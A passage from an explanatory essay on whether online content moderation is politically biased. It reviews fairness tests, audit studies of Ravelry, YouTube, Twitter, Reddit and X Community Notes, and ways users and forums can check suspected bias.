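Still, the disagreement over how many posts to remove could lead both sides to complain even if the moderator favours neither. For example, Democrats might want 70 out of 100 hateful posts removed and Republicans 55, while both agree about which posts are worst. A moderator who removes the worst 62 would leave up eight that Democrats wanted removed and take down seven that Republicans wanted kept. Each side could point to real posts as evidence, and each may assume that the moderator favours the other.

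A moderator's own standard also affects some groups more than others. In *Whose Judgments Count?* (Chen and Lee, 2026), 16,221 Americans judged comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. Women were slightly more likely than men to want a comment removed (33 against 30 per cent), although they did not rate the comments as more toxic. Chen and Lee then used these judgements to simulate moderation teams of 20 people. When the share of men on a team rose from 10 to 90 per cent, the amount of toxicity it removed, as measured by women's ratings, fell from 22.5 to 12 per cent.

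Each simulated moderator's decision was one person's earlier judgement of a comment, so the moderators were not trying to favour men. The study compared demographic groups and did not simulate teams of Republicans and Democrats. But if the parties differ as much over removal as Solomon and colleagues found, a forum whose moderators mostly come from one party could enforce that party's standard in the same way.

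Removals can also change how friendly a forum looks to the people who remain. In the mathematical model in *Spiral of Silence*, removing toxic posts leaves readers in the majority with more content they agree with and readers in the minority with less. The paper warns that users may worsen this by reporting opponents' posts to silence them, especially during elections or protests. On Hacker News, some accounts flag only stories from the other side, and dang says the moderators usually take away their flagging rights when they find them.

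## Are users who complain of biased moderation right?

Users who say that moderators penalise their side more than the other are often right. Most researchers who have counted removals or suspensions found that one side had more of them. The users may still be wrong to call this bias, because that side may also have broken the rules more often.

### Two tests of fairness

Jiang, Robertson and Wilson (2020), in *Reasoning about Political Bias in Content Moderation*, borrow two tests from research on the fairness of algorithms. The first, independence, requires moderators to remove the same share of each side's posts. If *M* means that moderators remove a post, and A and B are the two sides, independence holds when

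P(*M* | A) = P(*M* | B)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that moderators remove a post, given that it comes from side A.

Separation requires equal rates only among posts that are alike in whatever justifies removal, such as hate speech. If *J* stands for those features, separation holds when, for every value of *J*,

P(*M* | A, *J*) = P(*M* | B, *J*)

In the simplest case, *J* records only whether a post breaks a rule. Suppose each side writes 1,000 posts on a forum, and the moderators catch 80 per cent of the rule-breaking posts and leave the others alone.

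| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts written | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rule-breaking posts | 100 | 50 |
| Posts removed | 80 | 40 |
| Removal rate, all posts | 8% | 4% |
| Removal rate, rule-breaking posts | 80% | 80% |
| Rule-breaking posts left up | 20 | 10 |

The moderation in the table satisfies separation but not independence. A member of side A can truthfully say that moderators remove A's posts at twice the rate of B's. A member of side B can truthfully reply that twice as many rule-breaking posts from A as from B are still up. Either number looks like proof of bias to someone who hasn't seen the rest of the table.

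The moderators could satisfy independence by removing only 40 of A's posts, but then they would catch 40 per cent of A's rule-breaking posts and 80 per cent of B's. If one side breaks the rules more often, moderators can't pass both tests unless they remove rule-breaking and innocent posts at the same rate. Jiang and his co-authors therefore prefer separation for judging moderation.

Users can still have reason to complain under separation if moderators make mistakes. Suppose moderators also remove 2 per cent of each side's innocent posts, which is 18 of A's and 19 of B's. They still treat the two sides alike, but mistakes now make up 18 per cent of A's removals and 32 per cent of B's. Members of side B who compare their removed posts will find that nearly a third were innocent.

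### A debate forum for knitters

Researchers can rarely test separation on a real forum, because removed posts usually disappear. One exception is Big Issues Debate, a group on Ravelry, a social network for knitters and other textile crafters. Its moderators cross out the offending part of a post, usually leave it legible and give a reason. For *Perceptions of Censorship and Moderation Bias in Political Debate Forums* (2018), Shen, Yoder and colleagues collected 350,376 posts that 3,320 users wrote there between October 2007 and June 2017.

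Conservatives were in the minority, and one complained that they were outnumbered at least 50 to 1 and that the moderators were biased too. A more liberal user said of the claim that moderators treated conservatives unfairly, "I don't think that's true, but then I wouldn't, would I?"

Shen and colleagues sorted users by viewpoint using the "agree" and "disagree" buttons on every post. If a user's posts in a thread drew more disagreement than agreement, the researchers counted that user as holding the minority view in that thread. Users who held the minority view in most of their threads were classed as minority-view users. To check this method, two people read 40 posts and judged whether each leaned liberal or conservative, and their judgments closely matched the clicks.

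The researchers also needed to know who was behaving badly, so they used software to sort sentences into ten types by what the writer was doing, such as making a claim or telling a personal story. Counting swear words would not have helped, since the group allows swearing and people can be insulting without it. Personal reactions, exclamations ("Le sigh") and challenges to other people's views were much more common in moderated posts. The more strongly a post showed any of these three types, the riskier the researchers rated it.

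They then estimated how each feature changed the odds of moderation, meaning the number of posts moderated for each one left alone.

| Feature | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Writer is a minority-view user | 5.685 |
| Riskier speech (one standard deviation) | 1.649 |
| More moderation in the past 30 days (one standard deviation) | 1.328 |

At average levels of risky speech and recent moderation, the odds of being moderated were nearly six times as high for a minority-view user's post as for a majority-view user's. The gap did not change significantly as posts became riskier. This is evidence against separation and supports the conservatives' complaint.

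Some users thought instead that the moderators picked on particular people regardless of politics. The last row gives this some support, though mostly for majority-view users. A one-standard-deviation increase in recent moderation raised the odds by a third for them, but by only about a tenth for minority-view users. Shen and colleagues suggest that minority-view users may become more careful after a warning.

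The measures are rough, so the true gap could be smaller. One post could be much ruder than another with the same risk score. Readers may also click "disagree" on a liberal's post because it is obnoxious, so some users may have been classed as "minority-view" because of their manner rather than their opinions.

### Is the bias negligible?

Despite the odds ratio of 5.685, Shen and colleagues call the effect of the bias negligible and argue that users exaggerate it. They base this on a Cohen's *d* of 0.1324. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Cohen's *d* is like the Hedges' *g* in Krismer's meta-analysis, but without the correction for sample size.

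The usual way to convert an odds ratio gives a very different answer. *A systematic review and meta analysis on digital mental health interventions* uses this formula to put the results of medical studies on one scale:

*d* = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

For an odds ratio of 5.685, the calculation is 1.738 × 0.551, which gives a *d* of about 0.96, a large effect. *How big is a big odds ratio?*, by Chen, Cohen and Chen, uses another method that accounts for how common the outcome is. If the outcome happens to 1 per cent of the comparison group, an odds ratio of 3.47 is equivalent to a *d* of 0.5, and 6.71 to a *d* of 0.8. The Ravelry odds ratio falls between the two.

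If moderation is rare, comparing the raw percentages of posts moderated should give a value near 0.13. The table shows three invented forums with the same odds ratio. In the last column, *d* is the difference between the two percentages divided by the typical spread within a group.

| Majority's posts moderated | Minority's posts moderated | *d* from raw percentages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.14 |
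| 3% | 15% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 59% | 0.86 |

Ravelry was probably most like the first forum. Shen and colleagues' model predicts that even very risky posts had at most about a 4 per cent chance of being moderated.

The small *d* describes what happens to a typical post reasonably well, since moderators leave nearly all posts alone whoever writes them, but it is a poor measure of how unequal the risk is. At the rates in the first row, a conservative who wrote 1,000 posts would have 17 moderated and a liberal who wrote as many would have 3, a difference the conservative would be right to notice.

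The claim that users exaggerate the bias is also hard to support from this study. Shen and colleagues quote angry users but did not ask them how large they thought the bias was, so there are no user estimates to compare with the measured bias.

### Why other people's posts escape

Most of the moderated users on Ravelry accepted that they had broken a rule but complained that others had done the same and got away with it. One wrote of seeing "certain liberals constantly get away with rule breaking". Users could get this impression by noticing some violations more than others, but the odds ratio suggests that it was at least partly accurate.

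The moderators may not have been the cause, because they were responding to posts that users had flagged. Shen and colleagues point out that a majority-view user has fewer opponents with a reason to flag them. Imagine a group with 90 liberals and 10 conservatives, where each member has a 1 per cent chance of flagging any rule-breaking post by an opponent and never flags an ally. The chance that at least one person flags the post is

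- for a liberal's post: 1 − 0.99<sup>10</sup> = 10%
- for a conservative's post: 1 − 0.99<sup>90</sup> = 60%

If the moderators uphold every one of these flags, they will penalise conservatives' rule-breaking posts at six times the rate of liberals', even if they judge every post they see correctly. The conservatives would be right that enforcement was unequal, but mistaken if they thought the moderators intended it. The same could happen on Hacker News, which also relies on user flags, if one side of a dispute has many more members there.

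The study couldn't separate unequal flagging from bias in the moderators' own decisions. Flags on Ravelry are private, and the moderators don't sign their edits, so nobody outside the team can compare a moderator's politics with the posts they penalised. Vague rules such as "Behave civilly" let moderators judge opponents more strictly, and also let users who have been rude believe that they were civil.

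### Comments on YouTube

In the two YouTube audits, a large difference between the sides disappeared after the researchers adjusted for behaviour. *Bias Misperceived* (Jiang, Robertson and Wilson, 2019) studied 84,068 comments on 258 political videos. The researchers downloaded the comments in January 2018 and again in June, and counted any that were gone by June as moderated. They classified videos as left- or right-leaning by how often registered Democrats and Republicans on Twitter shared the website of the channel that made them.

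Comments disappeared more often under right-leaning videos (4.20 per cent) than under left-leaning ones (2.35 per cent). The comments under right-leaning videos also contained more swearing, which included racial slurs, and the videos themselves had more dislikes and were more often judged false by fact-checkers. A conservative who knew only the percentages could reasonably suspect YouTube of bias.

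The researchers therefore compared comments that were alike in these respects. They used the wording of each comment, the video's views, likes and dislikes, how politically extreme the channel was, whether the video was false and whether a fact-check had already appeared. They calculated a propensity score from these features, which is the probability that a comment with such features would be under a right-leaning video. They then matched each comment with the two from the other side that had the closest scores.

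After matching, the rates were 2.51 per cent for left-leaning videos and 2.52 per cent for right-leaning ones. The confidence interval for the difference ran from −0.17 to 0.16 percentage points, so the gap is unlikely to exceed about 7 per cent of the typical rate. The 2020 paper reports that the same data fail the independence test and pass the separation test.

Other differences remained after the matching. Comments were more likely to disappear under videos from politically extreme channels (3.57 against 2.36 per cent) and under false videos (3.32 against 1.17 per cent). More of the extreme channels in the data were on the right than on the left, which may help explain why conservatives felt targeted.

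Jiang and colleagues conclude that conservatives were mistaken about YouTube, but their study supports a narrower claim because it classified the politics of videos, not of commenters. If a conservative's comment under a liberal video disappeared, it counted as a comment lost by the left-leaning group. Conservative commenters could therefore have lost more comments than liberal ones even though the study found no difference between the two groups of videos. The researchers also couldn't tell whether YouTube, the video's owner or the commenter had deleted a comment.

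The result also depended on where the researchers drew the line between left and right. When they excluded channels close to the political centre, gaps reappeared, some against left-leaning videos and some against right-leaning ones. These gaps make the near-identical figures of 2.51 and 2.52 per cent look less conclusive, but they don't support a claim of consistent bias against conservatives.

### When the controls are biased

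Conservatives could also object that some of the features used for matching reflect bias. If fact-checkers are too quick to call right-leaning videos false, matching on their verdicts makes unfair moderation look justified. Jiang and colleagues simulated this by changing some of the verdicts on one side's videos. A slight bias among fact-checkers didn't change the main result. But when the researchers assumed a strong bias against the right, and so also counted right-leaning videos rated "half true" as true, the moderation appeared biased against the right too.

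Dislikes raise a similar problem that the study didn't test. Jiang and colleagues matched on dislikes because a heavily disliked video may attract more people who flag comments. If those people are political opponents, the comments are disappearing because of unequal flagging, and matching on dislikes would hide one of the things users complain about.

The researchers chose the three risky kinds of speech from what Ravelry's moderators had penalised. If the moderators had unfairly penalised a style of writing that conservatives favoured, the study would have counted that style as risky and underestimated the bias.

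The invented forum from earlier shows how much can depend on the choice of *J*. Suppose all 100 of A's rule-breaking posts contain insults on the moderators' list of banned words. Side B has 50 such posts and another 50 with equally nasty insults that aren't on the list. The moderators still remove 80 of A's posts and 40 of B's.

| What *J* measures | A's posts removed | B's posts removed | Separation |
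|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a listed insult | 80 of 100 | 40 of 50 | Holds |
| Contains an equally nasty insult | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 | Fails |

The moderators have applied their list evenly, but the list is harder on side A. An auditor who defines *J* by the forum's own rules will find no bias, but will not have answered side A's complaint about the rules.

Leaving out the controls would be no better, because any difference in behaviour would then look like bias. A more promising approach is to define *J* by a standard the complaining side accepts.

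### Misinformation, judged by Republicans

In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mohsen Mosleh and four colleagues examined 9,000 Twitter users who had posted about the 2020 American election, half with a hashtag supporting Donald Trump and half with one supporting Joe Biden. *Social media users' actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences* (Mosleh 2024) reports that Twitter had suspended 19.6 per cent of the Trump group and 4.5 per cent of the Biden group by July 2021. Twitter's suspensions therefore failed the test of independence by a wide margin.

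However, the Trump group had also shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites. Eight professional fact-checkers and a politically balanced group of ordinary people rated the sites. According to Reason's *Can Differences in 'Misinformation' Sharing Explain Political Disparities in Social Media Suspensions?*, the difference remained when the researchers used only the ratings of the Republicans in that group, so it is hard to blame on liberal fact-checkers. The researchers found a similar pattern in seven other datasets covering 16 countries.

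These results show that a politically neutral rule against misinformation would have penalised Trump's supporters more, but not that Twitter applied such a rule neutrally. The researchers didn't know why Twitter had suspended each account, and they say their analysis can't rule out bias. *New Studies Shed Light on Misinformation, News Consumption, and Content Moderation* (Iyer, 2024) quotes their conclusion that political orientation was "not a unique predictor" of suspension. Political orientation and the quality of shared news were correlated, so the suspension rates alone can't show which of them mattered.

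Other events in those nine months also complicate the comparison. In *Scientists Respond to FTC Inquiry into Tech Censorship* (Jackson, 2025), the researcher David Broniatowski notes that Twitter removed 70,000 accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. If some of the suspended Trump supporters were among them, Twitter may have suspended those users for reasons other than the links they had shared.

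The attack seems to have changed the balance of removals on Facebook too. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) found no major partisan bias in the posts that disappeared from news pages during an ordinary period, but right-leaning pages lost a disproportionate number of posts around the time of the attack. Users who complained in January could have been describing a different pattern of enforcement from those who complained a few months earlier.

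Jackson collected fourteen replies from researchers, and most of those who addressed the question thought differences in behaviour explained why conservatives faced more moderation. Broniatowski's research found that Facebook removed vaccine-sceptical accounts at 2.13 times the rate of pro-vaccine ones. He thinks right-leaning content was probably affected more as a result. But Facebook also seems to have removed some pro-vaccine content, so he attributes the pattern to flawed enforcement rather than political bias.

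The same imbalance appears when ordinary users do the checking. On X (formerly Twitter), users can propose a "Community Note" correcting a misleading post. A note counts as helpful only if people who usually disagree with each other rate it helpful. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024. Posts by Republicans drew about 60 per cent of all proposed notes and 70 per cent of the 19,569 rated helpful, 2.3 times as many helpful notes as posts by Democrats.

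Users rated 10.4 per cent of the notes on Republican posts helpful, compared with 6.8 per cent of those on Democratic posts. If Republicans had received more notes because Democrats were more eager to write about their opponents, many of those notes should have been frivolous, and a smaller share should have won the agreement from both sides that a helpful rating requires. Republicans were not simply posting more either, since Democrats wrote the larger share of posts in a random sample.

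This is some of the best evidence that the two groups behaved differently, because neither the company nor a panel of experts decided which posts were misleading. But users chose which posts to check, so the notes are not a random sample of falsehoods. Notes also add context to posts without removing them, so the study doesn't show whether X's moderators fairly decided which posts to remove.

### Reddit moderators who favour their own side

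Evidence that moderators favour their own side comes from Reddit, where volunteers decide what to remove. Justin Huang of the University of Michigan and two colleagues estimated the politics of moderators and commenters in more than a hundred local communities. The study covered over 600 million comments, according to *Study reveals Reddit moderators are censoring opposing views in Subreddits* (Çıtak, 2024). Huang said that moderators were more likely to remove comments whose politics opposed their own, and that this was not limited to one side (Godfrey, 2024, *U-M study explores how political bias in content moderation on social media*).

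This finding is more informative than a simple count of removed comments because it takes the moderator's own politics into account. If conservatives lost more comments only because they were ruder, conservative moderators should also remove more comments from conservatives than from liberals. Rudeness could still explain the pattern if people behave worse in communities where they are outnumbered, since a conservative who is polite among allies might start fights on a liberal forum. To rule this out, researchers have to compare comments that are equally rude.

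Bias in both directions would be easy to miss in an audit of a whole platform. Imagine two communities in which each side writes the same number of comments:

| Moderators' politics | Left-leaning comments removed | Right-leaning comments removed |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 5% | 10% |
| Right | 10% | 5% |
| Both communities together | 7.5% | 7.5% |

A conservative in the first community and a liberal in the second would both be right that their moderators were against them, even though an auditor who looked only at the last row would find no bias. If the two users argued about whether "Reddit" was biased, each could produce real evidence.

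Across Reddit as a whole, however, both users and moderators lean left on average, according to Huang. If all moderators were equally biased against their political opponents, conservatives would therefore meet hostile ones more often than liberals would.

By contrast, Solomon and colleagues found in a survey experiment that neither party was harsher on authors from the other side. But their participants were judging hateful posts about ethnic and religious groups, which people may find easy to condemn whoever wrote them. Reddit moderators also judge ordinary political comments, in communities that they helped to build and may want to keep congenial. The survey shows that people can be even-handed about hate speech, but volunteer moderators may not be even-handed about opinions that are merely unwelcome.

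### When the sides want different rules

Separation can settle whether moderators apply a rule evenly, but only if people accept the rule. In a survey of 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2021, Appel and colleagues found that many Republicans don't accept a rule against falsehoods.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The company should remove it | 69% | 34% |
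| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |

Even a platform that passes the test of separation can therefore look biased to a Republican who thinks false posts should stay up. If Republicans share more falsehoods, most of the removals this person considers mistakes will be of posts from their own side.

Democrats applied their stricter standard unevenly. They wanted to remove 75 per cent of the false headlines that suited Republicans, but only 64 per cent of those that suited their own party. Republicans wanted to remove about a third of each kind. A forum that relied on reports from Democrats like these would therefore receive more reports of Republican falsehoods, even if both parties posted the same number. Republicans would then have some reason to suspect the reporting system.

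### A neutral rule that silences one side

Both fairness tests cover only the posts people write. In *Spiral of Silence*, Bao and Liu use a mathematical model to show how a neutral rule could affect whether people write at all. The model's moderators remove the same share of each side's toxic posts, so separation holds by design. The rule can still affect civil writers on one side more than on the other, even if both sides have the same number of toxic users.

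The model assumes that people like being read when readers approve and dislike it when they don't. In simplified form,

value of posting = chance of surviving moderation × reach × average reaction + personal motives

Civil posts always survive. When the moderators remove toxic posts, the civil ones face less competition and reach more readers. Whether the writer welcomes this depends on the average reaction. If a hostile response hurts as much as an approving one pleases, the reaction to a civil post works out as

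average reaction = 0.25 − *α* × *o*

Here *o* is the share of readers on the other side, and *α* is how much readers care about a post's politics rather than its tone, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (nothing else matters).

Suppose 70 per cent of a forum's users are on side A and *α* is 0.5. For a writer from side A, 30 per cent of users are opponents, and the expected reaction is 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10. For a writer from side B, 70 per cent are opponents, and the expected reaction is 0.25 − 0.35 = −0.10. Stricter moderation brings both writers more readers, which encourages the one from side A and discourages the one from side B. Civil members of side B therefore write less, even though the moderators have removed none of their posts.

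On this forum, stricter moderation encourages civil writers on one side and discourages those on the other when *α*, which measures how much readers care about politics, is between about 0.36 and 0.83. Below that range it encourages civil writers on both sides, and above it, it discourages both. Showing people mostly posts they agree with would protect side B's writers from hostile readers, but fewer people would see their posts. A site with a single front page, such as Hacker News, gives them little of this protection.

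If the model is right, members of side B could accurately say stricter moderation had made the forum worse for them, even though an audit of removals would find nothing wrong. They would be mistaken only if they concluded the moderators were removing their posts unfairly. Bao and Liu offer a theory and don't measure the size of the effect on any real forum. To find out, researchers could compare how many civil posts each side writes before and after a forum tightens its rules on toxic language, and check whether the smaller side falls behind.

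## How can a suspicion of bias be checked, and what corrects a mistaken one?

Complaints from both sides may not show that moderation is fair, although moderators and editors often say they prove it. Committed users may feel mistreated whatever the moderators do, and then both sides will complain whether or not the moderation is biased. The complaints would be good evidence of fairness if the side that benefits from a bias usually kept quiet.

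Suppose both sides complain with probability 0.95 when the moderation is fair and 0.90 when it is biased. The second figure is slightly lower because users whom the moderators favour are a little more likely to be content. Someone who starts at 50 per cent, with no idea whether the moderation is fair, and then hears complaints from both sides should conclude

P(fair | both sides complain) = (0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51

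The complaints from both sides have made fairness about one percentage point more likely. They would be much stronger evidence of fairness on a forum whose favoured users seldom complain. If both sides complained in only 30 per cent of cases where moderation was biased, hearing from both would raise the probability of fairness to 76 per cent. Moderators who cite such complaints in their defence are therefore assuming that a side they favoured would notice the favouritism and not complain.

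An onlooker learns more from silence. With the original figures, the chance that at least one side keeps quiet is 5 per cent under fair moderation and 10 per cent under biased moderation. If one side keeps quiet, the probability of bias rises from 50 to 67 per cent.

Complaints from a single side are weak evidence of bias. If side A complains with probability 0.99 when the moderators are biased against it and 0.96 when they are not, its complaints raise the probability of bias only from 50 to about 51 per cent. A hundred complaints add little if the same habit of noticing produced them all. A complaint is stronger evidence when it names a removed post and a similar one that the moderators left up, because other people can compare the two.

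### Checks a user can make

Almost anything that happens on a forum is compatible with "the mods are against us", so a user who wants to check that suspicion should first write down a claim that a count could refute, and the result that would refute it. For "Most comments about Google here are hostile", the user can count how many of those comments are hostile and how many are not. For "They remove our rule-breaking comments more often than theirs", the user can compare the two sides' removal rates among comments that broke the rules, which is the test of separation.

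Committing to a standard beforehand seems to help, though only narrowly. In *Are Preconceptions Postconceptions?*, Lilley and Wheaton (2024) surveyed 2,000 Americans about issues such as climate change, gun control and racial bias in policing. Some participants said what they would think if a certain fact were true, for instance if NASA had counted 19 of the past 20 years among the hottest on record. On average, they said such facts would change their views. Other participants learned that the facts were true, but their views hardly differed from those of people who had learned nothing. Most of this resistance was to facts that didn't suit a participant's politics.

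At the end of the survey, the researchers told the first group that the facts were true. They mostly kept to what they had said they would think, though some may have repeated their earlier answers just to look consistent. But each had answered in advance only one of two related questions, such as whether climate change is happening and whether governments should act strongly against it. On the other question, they resisted the facts almost as much as people who had made no commitment. A forum user might likewise accept that removal rates are equal, as they had promised to, but then decide that the moderators must be hiding their bias in the rankings. A week after the survey, much of the participants' resistance had returned on the first question too.

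The next step is to choose posts at random, because a list made from memory will contain the posts that annoyed the user. Suppose someone believes that at least 80 per cent of the comments that take a side on Google are hostile to it. They number all such comments from the past month, draw 100 with a random number generator, and find that 58 are hostile. The margin of error, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

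1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.10

so the true share is probably between 48 and 68 per cent. The user was wrong about 80 per cent, but the sample can't distinguish an evenly split site from one that leans against Google. Halving the margin would take four times as many comments.

Unequal enforcement is much harder to detect than a hostile majority, because removals are rare. Suppose moderators remove 8 per cent of side A's posts and 4 per cent of side B's. With 100 posts from each side, the margin of error is about 6.6 percentage points, which is larger than the 4-point gap. A user would need roughly 550 posts from each side to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. One person can check for a hostile majority in an evening, but checking removal rates takes much longer and is possible only if the removed posts are still visible.

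People checking for bias can also count the wrong thing. Reddit users sometimes accuse moderators of removing posts that criticise them. Weld and colleagues found that the average community in their sample removed 102 posts or comments that did not mention the moderators for every one that did. This supports the researchers' point that removals hide little of what users say about moderators. But it doesn't rule out bias, because the ratio also depends on how often people mention moderators. If only one post in 500 mentioned them, those posts would be removed at about five times the rate of the rest.

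The person who suspects bias should then not be the only one deciding which posts are hostile or break a rule. They can remove the usernames, the votes and any sign of what the moderators did, then give the posts to one person from each side. On Ravelry, Shen and colleagues also gave their two judges the thread title and the preceding post, since a reply can be hard to interpret by itself. The judges agreed closely with the users' clicks, with a kappa of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

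Opponents will probably agree less about whether a post is uncivil. If each calls 50 posts out of 100 uncivil and they agree on 80, kappa is 0.6, because they would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. The 40 posts that both called uncivil are the ones to use for comparing removal rates. They can discuss the 20 disputed posts separately, since they may disagree there about what counts as uncivil rather than about the moderators.

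The judges should label the posts before giving any overall verdict, because a verdict can affect how people judge the details, as it did in Litovsky's experiment with a newspaper article. They should also say whom each fault harms, because people don't always see a fault as bias. Of the 17 people in that experiment who clearly thought the photograph was badly chosen, 10 said it was not biased against either side.

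A quicker check is to ask whether the same decision would seem fair if the sides were swapped. Suppose a moderator leaves up a comment that calls people who write code with AI incompetent. An AI enthusiast who thinks this shows bias can ask whether they would want the moderator to remove a comment that says the same of people who refuse to use AI. If they wouldn't, they are objecting to the decision only because the comment insults their own side.

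People who only imagine a case with the sides swapped tend to assure themselves they would have been fair, as the bias blind spot would predict. It is better to write out the swapped version and show it to someone who has not seen the original. Even then, the swap may change more than which side is involved. For example, a threat against a small group that has recently been attacked may be more frightening than the same threat against a large and secure one.

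### Checks a forum can make

A public log of moderators' decisions would let outsiders compare how often moderators remove each side's posts. It would have to include the reported posts that moderators approved, because nobody can calculate a removal rate from removals alone. It should also record whether a user's flag prompted each decision. Otherwise readers could not tell biased moderators from fair ones who receive more reports about one side.

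The experts in *Content Moderation Futures* mostly favoured openness, partly because outsiders can't suggest improvements to a system they can't see. But a log that reproduced removed posts could help people game the system. It would also keep insults in circulation and might expose the people who wrote them to harassment.

Openness doesn't guarantee trust either. Ravelry's debate group shows users what its moderators have struck out, and it bars moderators from debating in threads they moderate. According to Shen and colleagues, the group was still notorious on the site for tension between users and moderators. Political debate attracts quarrels, so the tension might have been worse without these rules. But the visible record let the researchers test the conservatives' complaint.

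Shen and colleagues also propose software that would rate how inflammatory a post is and show the post beside similar ones that moderators had penalised. This would give the moderator and the user something specific to argue about. But if the earlier decisions were biased, the software could repeat the bias and make it look objective.

In a matched-pair audit, moderators judge two versions of a post that differ only in the side they attack. Solomon and colleagues similarly varied, at random, the party of the people who had supposedly written hateful posts. A forum could write 100 pairs and randomly assign the two versions of each to different moderators. Suppose the decisions match in 85 pairs. In the other 15, moderators remove only side A's post 11 times and only side B's post 4 times.

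Moderators vary in strictness, so a few mismatched pairs are expected. If moderators favoured neither side, each of the 15 mismatches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would happen about 12 per cent of the time. That result justifies a larger audit, but not a conclusion about bias. If 400 pairs showed the same proportions, chance would be a very poor explanation.

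The audit takes staff time, and moderators who know about it may be unusually careful. Mixing the invented posts into real threads would avoid that problem, but it would deceive users and show them hundreds of insults. The audit also tests only what moderators do with the posts they see, so it would miss any bias from unequal flagging, as may have happened on Ravelry.

If an audit does find bias, moderators could set their criteria before they look at individual cases. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* (Axt and To, 2024) describes an experiment in which this step eliminated gender bias in a hiring task. On a forum, moderators would replace "behave civilly" with a list of what counts as uncivil. The list could still be harder on one side than the other, but users could at least see it and argue about it.

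A forum can also ask users to review moderators' decisions. Shen and colleagues point to Slashdot, a technology news site where users with highly rated comments can become moderators and other users check their work. They warn that this system gives a minority little protection from the majority. If 70 per cent of a forum's users belong to one side, that side would have a majority on about 84 per cent of randomly chosen panels of five.

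The forum could give each side the same number of seats, or uphold a decision only when reviewers from both sides agree, much as X does with Community Notes. But requiring agreement would leave many disputes unresolved. Only about 9 per cent of the proposed notes that Renault and colleagues studied won that kind of agreement.

### Considering the opposite

People who have reached a mistaken conclusion may not do this counting, so psychologists have looked for simpler ways to correct them. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) ran two experiments, one on how people evaluate new evidence about social issues and the other on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite possibility reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

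According to Axt and To, participants assessing evidence on social issues considered whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite conclusion. This is very close to asking whether a moderator's decision would seem fair if the sides were swapped. People who already think they are being fair have no reason to change when asked to be fair, so a question that gives them something to do may work better.

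Axt and To call the approach widely successful. For example, it has reduced overconfidence when people listed reasons their answers to trivia questions might be wrong. But Axt and To also describe an experiment in which a related technique, thinking of an alternative explanation, helped only if people found the alternative believable. Users who can't imagine that the moderators are fair may therefore gain little from it.

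The benefit of considering the opposite can also be small. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* tested the technique on anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a figure one has already seen. Among people who had seen a high figure, it lowered the rating of a supplier's costs from 6.21 to 5.75 and the stated likelihood of using the supplier again from 73.5 to 68.2 per cent. Each change was about a third of the typical spread between participants, and both were statistically significant only in a one-sided test. Ratings of the supplier's service hardly changed. The participants also had no political loyalty to overcome.

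Considering the opposite may also make people doubt a belief that was correct. Axt and To say the technique may work partly because people who have two possibilities in mind split the difference between them. That helps if their first opinion was exaggerated. But a conservative on Ravelry who correctly believed that moderators penalised conservatives more often would also become less sure of it. Considering the opposite is therefore a good reason to count how often moderators penalise each side, but it can't replace that count.

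Both moderators and users could use the technique. Axt and To suggest that parole board members give reasons for the opposite decision before they vote, and a moderator could do the same before removing a post. As of 2024, however, Axt and To knew of no study that had used the technique to reduce discrimination between social groups.

### Do explanations help?

Users who don't know why a post disappeared can easily assume the reason was political, so explaining removals seems an obvious remedy. *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) found that Reddit's human moderators were generally fair but that users sometimes reacted badly to their decisions. It cites earlier research in which users who received explanations were less likely to break the rules again, and suggests that explanations might also make moderation seem fairer.

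Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, review some evidence for that suggestion. They report that a 2019 study by Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert linked explanations to greater engagement and a stronger sense of fairness. They add that people who keep posting after an explanation may have accepted the rule, or may only have learned to get round it. They also cite a 2023 study in which pointing users to general community guidelines made moderation seem less fair, while transparent explanations improved trust. A notice such as "Your comment broke our guidelines" may therefore do more harm than good.

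Zhou and colleagues studied 11.8 million moderation messages that 9.3 million Reddit users received between 2021 and 2025. They classed users who then posted much less as self-censoring, those who kept having posts removed as resistant, and the rest as compliant. Compliance was highest and self-censorship lowest when the message came from a bot. Self-censorship was highest when the message came from an anonymous account shared by the whole moderating team.

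The comparison doesn't establish that people take a bot's message less personally, though they may. Communities tend to give bots simple jobs, such as catching a missing label in a title, and users may find those removals easier to accept whoever explains them. The researchers also guessed from the account's name whether a bot or a person had sent each message.

Longer explanations reduced resistance to routine removals but could backfire when the violation was serious. Zhou and colleagues tested 480 combinations of wording and circumstances, and only 33 had effects that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, so there is no general rule for writing a good explanation.

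None of these outcomes measures perceived bias. A user who keeps posting within the rules but is privately convinced that the moderators are crooked counts as compliant. Every user in the analysis had received a message, so the analysis can't show what would have happened without one.

### Who decides, and what they decide

A platform might instead try to win trust by changing who makes the decisions. Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*, tested this with 93 American Facebook users. They chose nine real posts that people strongly disagreed about removing. Each participant saw four of them and was told that Facebook had either removed the post or left it up, and that the decision came from a paid contractor, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. In fact, the researchers had assigned both the decisions and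 the decision-makers at random.

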